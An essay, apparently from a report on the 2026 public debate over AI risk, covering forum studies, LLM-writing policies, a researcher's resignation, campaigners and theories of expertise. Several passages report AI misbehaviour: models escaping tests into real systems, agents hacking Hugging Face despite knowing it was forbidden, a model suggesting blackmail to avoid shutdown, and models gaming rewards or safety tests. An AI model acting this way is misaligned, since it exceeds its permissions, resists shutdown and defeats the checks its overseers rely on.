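The evidence for this is thin. The researchers used a program that counts emotional words and found slightly more positive and negative words in comments on the tech forums. The share of negative words was 0.102 percentage points higher, or about one extra word in a thousand, and the gap for positive words was about half that. A forum where every member strongly expresses mixed feelings would produce the same result as a forum divided into two hostile sides.

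The press release also describes the tech community as divided and non-tech forums as treating AI as a force for good. But in the study, two of the three non-tech forums had more negative comments than positive, and the tech forums had a more positive tone on average.

The "tech" and "non-tech" groups also don't separate practitioners from outsiders. Almost 44% of the "tech" comments came from r/singularity, where anyone can speculate about the future, and r/MachineLearning wasn't among the top ten forums. The "non-tech" group includes r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog with close ties to LessWrong. The sample is also small. It includes 853 comments from r/ChatGPT over six months, while that forum received 5,800 on its busiest day.

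The table is more useful for looking at individual forums. On r/aiwars, where people argue over AI art, 249 people wrote an average of about five comments each, compared with 1.3 on r/technology. A few persistent people can set the tone of a forum like r/aiwars. The table also complicates the account of why r/accelerate was founded, because r/singularity had more positive than negative comments about AI in early 2023. r/singularity may have become sceptical later, as it added millions of members, or r/accelerate's founders may have wanted a forum with hardly any scepticism.

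A longer study suggests that the subjects that became more popular were the ones people argued about. *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) covers 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023. Discussion of fading subjects, such as self-driving cars, and of brief fashions, such as the metaverse, tended to be shallow and uncontroversial. Most emerging or returning subjects, including the replacement of workers and AI's effect on civilisation, drew discussion that was deeper, more spread out or more controversial. The data end just as the largest growth began. The trend didn't hold everywhere after that, since the share of r/ChatGPT posts about ethics and future AI fell.

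### Posts written by AI

Since ChatGPT's release, the number of posts on a forum can also grow without more people taking part. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write a long essay on AI risk in seconds. This undermines a filter that forums once had, because a well-organised post no longer shows that somebody spent hours on it and probably read the forum first. One LessWrong member called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that LLMs radically reduce, if not destroy. LLMs can also imitate a forum's style, so style is no longer a good sign that a newcomer has learned the forum's customs.

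Some moderators have responded with rules on AI content. For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the published rules of subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. Among subreddits in both collections, the share with rules on AI content more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. Such rules were much more common in large subreddits, including 17% of the largest 1%. They were also more common in subreddits about art or celebrities and less common in those where people support one another. More of the rules covered images than text, and moderators most often cited quality and authenticity as their reasons.

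These figures measure moderators' decisions, and they could rise even if the amount of AI-written text stayed the same. A rule can also exclude more people than it was meant to. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a forum for software with public code, banned projects written with AI. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that the new rules also set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience, and shut out posts translated by AI. Someone who had maintained useful software alone for years could fail those requirements. After a backlash, the moderators promised to revisit the rules.

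Under LessWrong's first rules on LLMs, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, people who used AI had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

LessWrong replaced its LLM policy in March 2026 with the one in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put LLM text in a labelled block. This covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text a person wrote but an LLM substantially revised. Light editing by an LLM needs no label, and neither does research done with its help, as long as authors write up the results in their own words. Software rejects posts with too much unlabelled text that looks machine-written, including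 posts by established members. First-time users may use almost no LLM text at all. People who aren't fluent in English may write in their own language and have an LLM translate it word for word, which r/opensource's new rules would not allow.

The moderators' main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. If someone writes that a result surprised them, readers learn something about the result, but only if the surprise was real. This matters especially for AI risk, where people often have little to go on except how confident others seem. Fifty posts that warn of extinction look like the judgement of fifty people, but if one model wrote them all from slightly different prompts, they are closer to a single opinion that nobody may actually hold.

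Members' objections were mostly practical. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates his drafts, has an LLM turn them into prose and edits the result. He feared that he would have to label several of his most popular posts and that readers would take them for junk. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector had given all four of his examples a score of zero. Other members could barely distinguish the labelled blocks from ordinary text, since they differed mainly in typeface.

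Another member, who worked similarly, was two-thirds of the way through a long series and said they saw no loss of quality. They later said that the drafts had turned out to be "basically useless" for other readers and that they were rewriting everything by hand. This is only one case, but it fits the moderators' claim that people, including some of the forum's most respected members, are bad at judging their own LLM-assisted writing.

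The Effective Altruism Forum was less strict at first. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA*, the head of the team that runs the forum preferred to judge posts case by case, citing one whose author might never have written up their ideas without an LLM. The forum later asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who hadn't used it wrote disclosures anyway, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the moderators started using a detector to label posts automatically.

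Software now makes many of the decisions about who gets to post. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member who read through LessWrong's rejected posts was surprised at how many the moderators had turned away as LLM-written or suspected of it. Another member counted only about a dozen rejections for LLM writing that moderators had made by hand in six months; software had made the vast majority. The moderators say that unlabelled AI text would swamp the site without the software, and the list of rejected posts gives this claim some support. But a detector can only estimate whether an LLM wrote a post, not whether the argument is good, so it will sometimes reject a sound criticism because a newcomer asked a chatbot to tidy the prose.

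## Who joined the AI risk debate outside the specialist forums?

Many people who joined the debate in 2026 had probably never seen LessWrong, where moderators can hold back a newcomer's post. They came across existential risk on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced there that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. Five days later, the first of his seven posts had 169 million views, about fourteen times the membership of r/ChatGPT.

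### What Coxon claimed and who agreed

Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model gains most of its general abilities. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at almost everything, and self-improving AI does the research needed to build its own successors.

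A fuller version of Coxon's argument appears in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He argued that their researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo quotes a later post in which Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

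Coxon's most striking claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his colleagues, who were in a position to know what people at the labs think, confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

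They agreed less than this suggests. Coxon was writing about the period up to the end of the decade, then little more than three years away, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Amodei also wanted a milder remedy. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported that he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he wrote that pacing AI development didn't mean halting training.

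The replies are good evidence that some senior people at frontier labs seriously fear human extinction, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is. The Next Web made this point about Hubinger's 10% figure, which is a personal estimate for an unprecedented event.

### How politicians responded

Within about 48 hours, Lichtenberg reported, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), adds that Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna asked the House Speaker to hold a special session on AI. President Trump said he wasn't worried about extinction, but about what would happen if the United States lost the AI race.

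Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. On 30 September, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were trying to automate their own research, and guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

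*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Congress might well have received similar bills that autumn even if Coxon had kept his job. Sanders was already drafting his bill. That summer, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

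Some officials objected to the alarm but still wanted precautions. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that alarmism without solutions wasn't leadership and that the labs must take responsibility for their risks. He also said the United States would propose a warning system with China for AI incidents, Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

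### The replies to Coxon

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, in which a company exaggerates the danger of its product to make it sound powerful. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Elon Musk, whose company builds a rival to Anthropic's models, called the episode a "psy-op", although he has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%.

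Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because he had left before he owned any of it. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had worked there for four months and that employees' shares start to vest after six. He may still have a financial motive because he holds equity in OpenAI, though the ban he suggested would presumably hurt OpenAI too. His reply also doesn't answer the charge against Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. A better answer is that researchers have said such things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe. A stock market listing in 2026 can't explain why people held these views in 2023, although it could influence how a company lets its staff talk about them.

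Other critics asked how much Coxon could have learned in so short a time. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo cites a report that Coxon joined Anthropic in July, which doesn't match Coxon's own figure of four months. Either way, he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

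Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He could therefore describe what his colleagues believed and the pressure they felt, but he hadn't witnessed any misconduct at Anthropic. Some of the coverage made him sound like more of an authority on risk than he was. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a "safety researcher", although he worked on making models more capable.

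Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, thought Coxon was sincere but wrong about the danger. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the chance of complete extinction was so low that it "isn't worth discussing", but he wanted debate about smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Lambert disagrees with the labs mainly about self-improvement. People who expect an intelligence explosion reason that AI already speeds up AI research and beats people in some areas, such as mathematics, so it will eventually beat them in every area that matters for research. Lambert replied that AI's abilities are uneven. He expected AI to keep doing extremely well at mathematics and software, where it can pursue a clear goal, but to remain weak at intuition and creativity. People would also still limit how fast a company could build models and decide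 where to spend its resources. He called the result "lossy self-improvement", meaning that AI would help with research but the returns would be far smaller than the labs expect.

A reader commented under Lambert's essay that people had already lost control of AI systems without any self-improvement. During the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The reader cited an investigation which found that the agents knew this was forbidden but seldom refrained. Lambert had interpreted such behaviour more hopefully, as agents doing their assigned task in a way nobody had foreseen. The two mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether a system that does its task by forbidden means is under control. That disagreement would remain even if Lambert is right about self-improvement.

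Lambert also thought that working at a frontier lab distorts people's judgement. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, was much ruder about this and called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained that the claim was too vague to assess. He used a standard formula in which risk is the product of three things:

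risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposed population is clear enough, since it includes everyone alive and everyone who might live later. But Benthall argued that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. People can study the properties of an earthquake or a virus, but "AI" covers everything from a chatbot to a system nobody has built. He also wondered which outcomes an Anthropic researcher considered "similarly bad" to extinction. People usually mean a permanent loss of human control, but those who warn the public don't always say so.

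The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) opens with a prank from its author's student days. The author falsely told a room full of humanities students that a computer virus was spreading through their machines, and they screamed, pulled out cables and ran. Most people who read Coxon's post were about as able to check it as those students were to check the virus claim. But the prankster knew the alarm was false, and nobody has produced evidence that Coxon or Hubinger disbelieves what he wrote.

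### Why this post spread

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer people than Coxon. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got roughly 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and on 13 September it had about 28 times as many as Leike's.

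The posts received 169 million views, about 790,000 likes (one for every 214 views) and about 20,000 replies. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that they reached more than 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times. Few of these viewers moved on to the forums. r/singularity gained only about 20,000 more members that September than in a usual month, and some of those may have joined for other reasons.

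paddo thinks the post went viral because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. That probably helped to keep the story going, but it can't be the whole explanation. Huamani reported that the posts passed 100 million overnight, so they were already spreading very fast by the time Hubinger's reply could have had much effect.

Lichtenberg suggests that the public reaction was an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When someone voices a fear, those who hear it find it a little more plausible and repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. This happens just as easily whether the warning is true or false.

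The number of people who agree with a claim can be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who studies it reaches the right answer 60% of the time. Two people study it separately and both announce that it's true. A third person studies it and concludes that it's false, but two conclusions outweigh one, so this person should still think the claim is 60% likely to be true, and publicly agrees. The fourth person can see that the third would have agreed whatever their own conclusion, so the third endorsement adds no information. That leaves the fourth person in the same position as the third, and they will agree too, as will everyone who follows. After a million endorsements, the chance that the claim is false is still 31%, the same as after two.

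The warnings from researchers may also be less independent than they look. An American critique of the AI safety community, published in Chinese translation by 虎嗅网 as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), argues that the people who assess AI companies belong to the same core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances as the people they assess. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

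The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used a different term, *preference cascade*, for what happened inside the labs. In a preference cascade, people who hid a belief because they thought it would make them look odd admit to it once they see others doing so. An availability cascade creates new beliefs instead. The lab employees' replies look like a preference cascade, since Coxon had written that executives "express fear privately". The public's reaction may have been mostly an availability cascade.

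Alternatively, the audience may already have been angry about AI for other reasons. According to Lichtenberg, three trackers found that US opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as attention to Sharma's post was fading. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Other polls found that at least 71% would oppose a data centre in their own area, making data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Many people were also worried about their jobs.

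This explanation fits the timing and doesn't exclude a cascade, as Lichtenberg points out, because a cascade starts more easily in an audience that is already worried. But the seven months between Sharma's post and Coxon's included the summer's hacking incidents as well as the data-centre backlash. Lambert thinks those incidents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics raised the stakes for people outside the industry. We can't separate the effects of these changes by comparing two posts.

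If anger about jobs and power bills did drive much of the sharing, the view count overstates how many people fear extinction. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up can enjoy seeing an insider call AI companies reckless without having any opinion on superintelligence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships.

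### PauseAI and its volunteers

Some newcomers had organised well before Coxon resigned. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, soon after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, the group reports thousands of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries, on a budget of under $600,000 over three years. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

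PauseAI argues that a politician can hear an excellent briefing on existential risk, believe it and still do nothing, because acting would annoy an industry her government is courting and no voter has written to her about AI. Da Rui and Fournes say they met such a politician at their conference in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support. They conclude that better arguments won't help much until politicians can see that voters care.

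Volunteers can therefore be useful without being skilled advocates. Da Rui and Fournes expect politicians to care more about how many letters they receive than how well the letters are written. A newcomer who repeats a familiar argument on LessWrong wastes the regulars' time, but a letter that repeats one still adds to the campaign's total, so outsiders can contribute much more easily. The size of the campaign, like the size of a cascade, shows how many people care but not whether they are right.

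A movement that grows this way might drift into general hostility to AI, or attract people its leaders don't want. Da Rui and Fournes list the drift into hostility as one of the strongest objections to their work, and say they have designed the organisation to prevent it. The risk of attracting unwanted people became a public controversy in April 2026.

On 10 April, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then tried to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. Reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, an online chat group that anyone could join. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

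PauseAI condemned the attack and said that the suspect had never been a member. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that, according to the group, he had joined the public server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, said that the server was distinct from her group's organising channels and that the man had never had an official role. She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and has always prohibited violence.

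Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, argued that they share responsibility even if they never mention violence, because talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that want regulation or a pause as violent. He thought ignoring people's concerns about technology could also feed resentment.

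A moderator could probably have done little about the suspect's 34 messages in two years. Campaigners often urge one another to act, and almost all of them mean a letter or a march. He was blunter on the forum of Stop AI, a group founded by two people Elmore had expelled from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protests. According to Stop AI, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but members there also lost contact with him.

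### Paid video creators

Other campaigners pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, on which it plans to spend $100,000 a month, or as much in six months as PauseAI spent in three years.

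The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, trained about a dozen creators who had previously covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change. The sponsors required 60% of what they made during the programme to be about AI's effects on society. This could include automation at work as well as catastrophe, so the creators had some choice about which kind of AI risk to discuss.

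Creators don't necessarily adopt their sponsors' views. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a video that ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he took the other views seriously.

The audience also influences what creators make. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A creator who learns from results like this will keep choosing the most frightening accurate detail, and viewers who see only those details will get a distorted picture even if every video is true.

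Opponents of AI regulation have more money than its supporters. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump back large political funds that call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said the money going to both sides had polarised the field and undermined policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

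### Accelerationists on X

The people who most wanted AI to advance faster also gathered on X. They called their movement effective accelerationism and put its abbreviation, "e/acc", in their profiles. Its best-known account was Beff Jezos, a satirical persona run by Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist who later started a hardware company. His followers included practitioners, such as startup founders, and well-known investors with money in the industry. They believed that faster technological progress would solve humanity's problems and saw regulators and safety campaigners as obstacles.

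The accelerationist movement peaked around 2024, and by 2026 few people on X still mentioned it. It may have faded because it got much of what it wanted: AI advanced quickly and the US government favoured the industry. The label also stopped distinguishing anyone once everybody agreed that AI mattered. Enthusiasts still have forums such as r/accelerate, and the political funds now make much of the case against regulation. Lambert expects the Coxon episode to harden the remaining accelerationists' views, because they can now dismiss every kind of AI risk by pointing to the people who predict extinction.

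### Who is still missing

The debate has a mass audience, but not everyone takes part in it. All eight AI researchers Lichtenberg names in his account of the resignations and warnings are men. Women are easier to find among the campaigners and creators, including Elmore and seven of the Frame fellows. These numbers are small and reflect whom journalists quote and whom a programme selects, not who reads or worries about AI.

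Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London. About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, and many of her viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room," she said. She mostly posts about AI and work, and thinks many people elsewhere are starting to feel AI's effects in a completely different way. If she's right, bringing them into the debate would also change which risks people discuss.

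Translation can also change the debate. Coxon warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, but 虎嗅网's Chinese version changed this to the end of the century, seventy years later. 虎嗅网 and 凤凰网 were both relaying what Americans had said, so their articles are evidence that the warning reached Chinese readers, but not of what those readers thought of it.

Newspaper editors choose whose opinions to print. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were about AI. Three researchers divided up the 74 and classified each by whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk (such as biased facial recognition), a long-term risk or no risk. The long-term category was broader than existential risk because it also included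 hypothetical scenarios.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Campaign groups and other NGOs | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The paper's totals for some kinds of author differ from these rows by one or two articles, but the pattern is clear. Academics wrote more than any other group, and politicians mostly wrote about AI without discussing risk. Only 11 of the 74 articles were mainly about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

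More of the academic authors came from computer science than from any other discipline. Nearly all of the computer scientists wrote about short-term risks, and none wrote an article about long-term risk. The academics who warned about the distant future came mainly from mathematics, economics and philosophy. The study can't show why, but the computer scientists may have thought long-term risk unlikely, or they may have considered it outside their expertise and written about the problems they knew.

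## Does training and deploying models make someone a better judge of AI risk?

People who train or deploy models know things that most outsiders don't, but judging whether AI will put millions of people out of work or kill everyone also depends on things that nobody learns by training a model. Many people assume that practitioners can judge these risks, which is partly why Coxon's resignation carried so much weight.

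### What practitioners know

One argument that practitioners judge AI risk better is that they have seen how models fail. Someone who has trained models for years has probably seen one score well on a test because its training data included the answers, or find a way to earn its reward without doing the task. Practitioners write down only some of what they learn, since failed training runs seldom lead to publishable papers. Their experience helps them tell a worrying result from one that will disappear when someone rewords the prompt.

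People at frontier labs also see new systems before anyone else. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that models had escaped from tests, some of their employees already knew. An outsider who argued that week that no model would do this was relying on older evidence, and skill in argument could not have made up for that.

Practitioners are also better able to notice technical errors. A campaigner who reads that a model "tried to copy itself" may picture a program loose on the internet, while a practitioner will ask whether the model had network access, what instructions the researchers gave it and how many of the runs ended that way.

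The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) call this kind of knowledge *contributory expertise*, which means enough expertise to contribute to the work of a field. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* argues that scientists' advice is valuable because of their specialist experience, without assuming that they have special access to the truth.

Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they had kept sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades and knew a lot about how the animals lived and how rainwater behaved on the fells. Collins and Evans concluded that in some respects the farmers had more expertise than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

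Hands-on experience counts as expertise in this example, which supports practitioners but supports some outsiders just as well, since the farmers were outsiders to radiation science. A nurse whose hospital has started using AI to decide which patients to see first has experience of one AI risk, harm to patients, that the people who trained the model usually lack.

Contributory expertise doesn't guarantee that someone is right. Martin Fleischmann co-founded research on cold fusion, the attempt to produce nuclear fusion at around room temperature. He knew far more about it than the members of the public who dismissed it, but Collins and Evans note that he still believed in it long after mainstream scientists had given up on it.

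### Learning a field without working in it

Some outsiders learn enough about a field to analyse it and hold an interesting conversation with its specialists, but not enough to do the work. Collins and Evans call this *interactional expertise*. Collins is the standard example. He spent so long studying physicists who search for gravitational waves that he could pass for an expert in discussion, though he couldn't run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

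If outsiders can learn this much, practitioners' ability to spot technical errors is less of an advantage than it first seems. Someone who reads the papers and questions the researchers can avoid most beginners' mistakes without training a model. AIDS activists in the United States learned the language of science so that they could represent the wider community in decisions about clinical trials. Journalists, officials and safety theorists can do the same with AI, but it takes a lot of work, and most of the people who shared Coxon's post had presumably not done it.

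Interactional expertise depends on specialists being willing to talk. Collins could question his physicists for years, but an outsider can't learn much about an unreleased model if its developers aren't allowed to discuss it. Part of the advantage that practitioners at frontier labs have therefore comes from secrecy, and they would lose that part if the labs published more.

Collins and Evans add a third category, *referred expertise*, for people who have contributed to one field and now work in a related one. A physicist complained to them that a project manager still didn't understand the project's main method after two years. One manager replied that coordinating so many specialists was itself technical work, and more sophisticated than work in a single laboratory. Collins and Evans think such managers, unlike a visiting sociologist, know from experience what contributing to a science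 involves. The chief executive of a frontier lab who used to do research would be in a similar position.

But they warn against stretching referred expertise very far. They argue that scientists who speak outside their own specialism have no more authority on a technical decision than any other citizen.

Most AI practitioners never work on frontier models. A practitioner may spend her career adapting small models to read invoices or find cracks in railway track. She knows a lot about how models fail in use, but she gets no early access to new systems and may never have worked on one that acts on its own. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a group in which 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Most of the "AI experts" whose views are reported in headlines probably had no access to the latest model before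 the public did.

### Why experience teaches some judgements and not others

Experience improves judgement only under certain conditions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors people make when they trust their intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters whose intuition was excellent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes two requirements on which they agreed, though they had expected to argue. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

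Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both requirements. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse sees many babies and soon finds out which ones were ill.

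Long-term political forecasting meets neither requirement. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. They don't blame the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

A practitioner's daily work is more like the nurse's. If a researcher expects a change in the training data to improve a model, a small experiment can often show within days whether it does, and after hundreds of these the researcher's hunches about training deserve some trust. Hunches about mass unemployment can't be tested this way, because it would develop over years and have many causes besides AI, and there can't be any feedback at all on hunches about extinction.

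Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a firm may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. They consider this pattern normal. They also argue that it leads to overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term errors is late or ambiguous. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. A lab researcher who sounds certain that AI will or won't cause extinction may have carried over confidence gained from training runs.

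Feedback sometimes misleads people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them. A developer could be misled in a milder way by adjusting a model until it passes a safety test. Each pass would look like evidence of growing skill at making models safe, even if the model had only learned to behave well on that test.

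This theory has two limits when applied to AI risk. First, it concerns intuition, and practitioners who run a careful experiment or write out an argument aren't relying on intuition alone. Second, outsiders get no better feedback on these questions than practitioners do. A philosopher who has written about extinction for thirty years has never found out whether any prediction of it was right. The theory therefore gives us a reason not to defer to practitioners about the distant effects of AI, but no reason to defer to their critics instead.

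### Questions that belong to several fields

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then spent years telling the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. On Ballantyne's account, expertise in a field requires both enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

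Trespassing is easy to spot when a chemist prescribes vitamins, but harder with what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which belong to several fields. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question, because it involves machine learning, computer security, how companies behave under competition and how governments act in an emergency. A machine learning researcher or a political scientist who answers it confidently is therefore trespassing.

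Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, and thinks each seldom works. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. A practitioner might say this about social science, arguing that nobody has studied a society with superintelligence. But it's hard to know that a field has nothing to contribute without learning it first.

Hubinger and Lambert both work on AI models, but they disagree sharply about the risk of extinction. Their disagreement rules out another defence, that machine learning has already settled the question.

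The last defence is that one's skills carry over, and sometimes they do. In one experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target, which wasn't where it seemed to be because light bends at the water's surface. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who hadn't. But the two tasks were nearly the same. Ballantyne draws on other research to argue that skills transfer much less easily between whole fields, and that people whose skills haven't transferred often believe they have. Even a trespasser with the right skills still lacks the other field's evidence.

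Trespassers could instead learn the other field, or limit themselves to a narrower question. Ballantyne also allows them to make conditional claims. For example, a practitioner might say that if a bank let a certain model make payments without human approval, the model would probably make some that nobody had authorised. The practitioner would leave it to people who know banks to judge whether any bank would do this.

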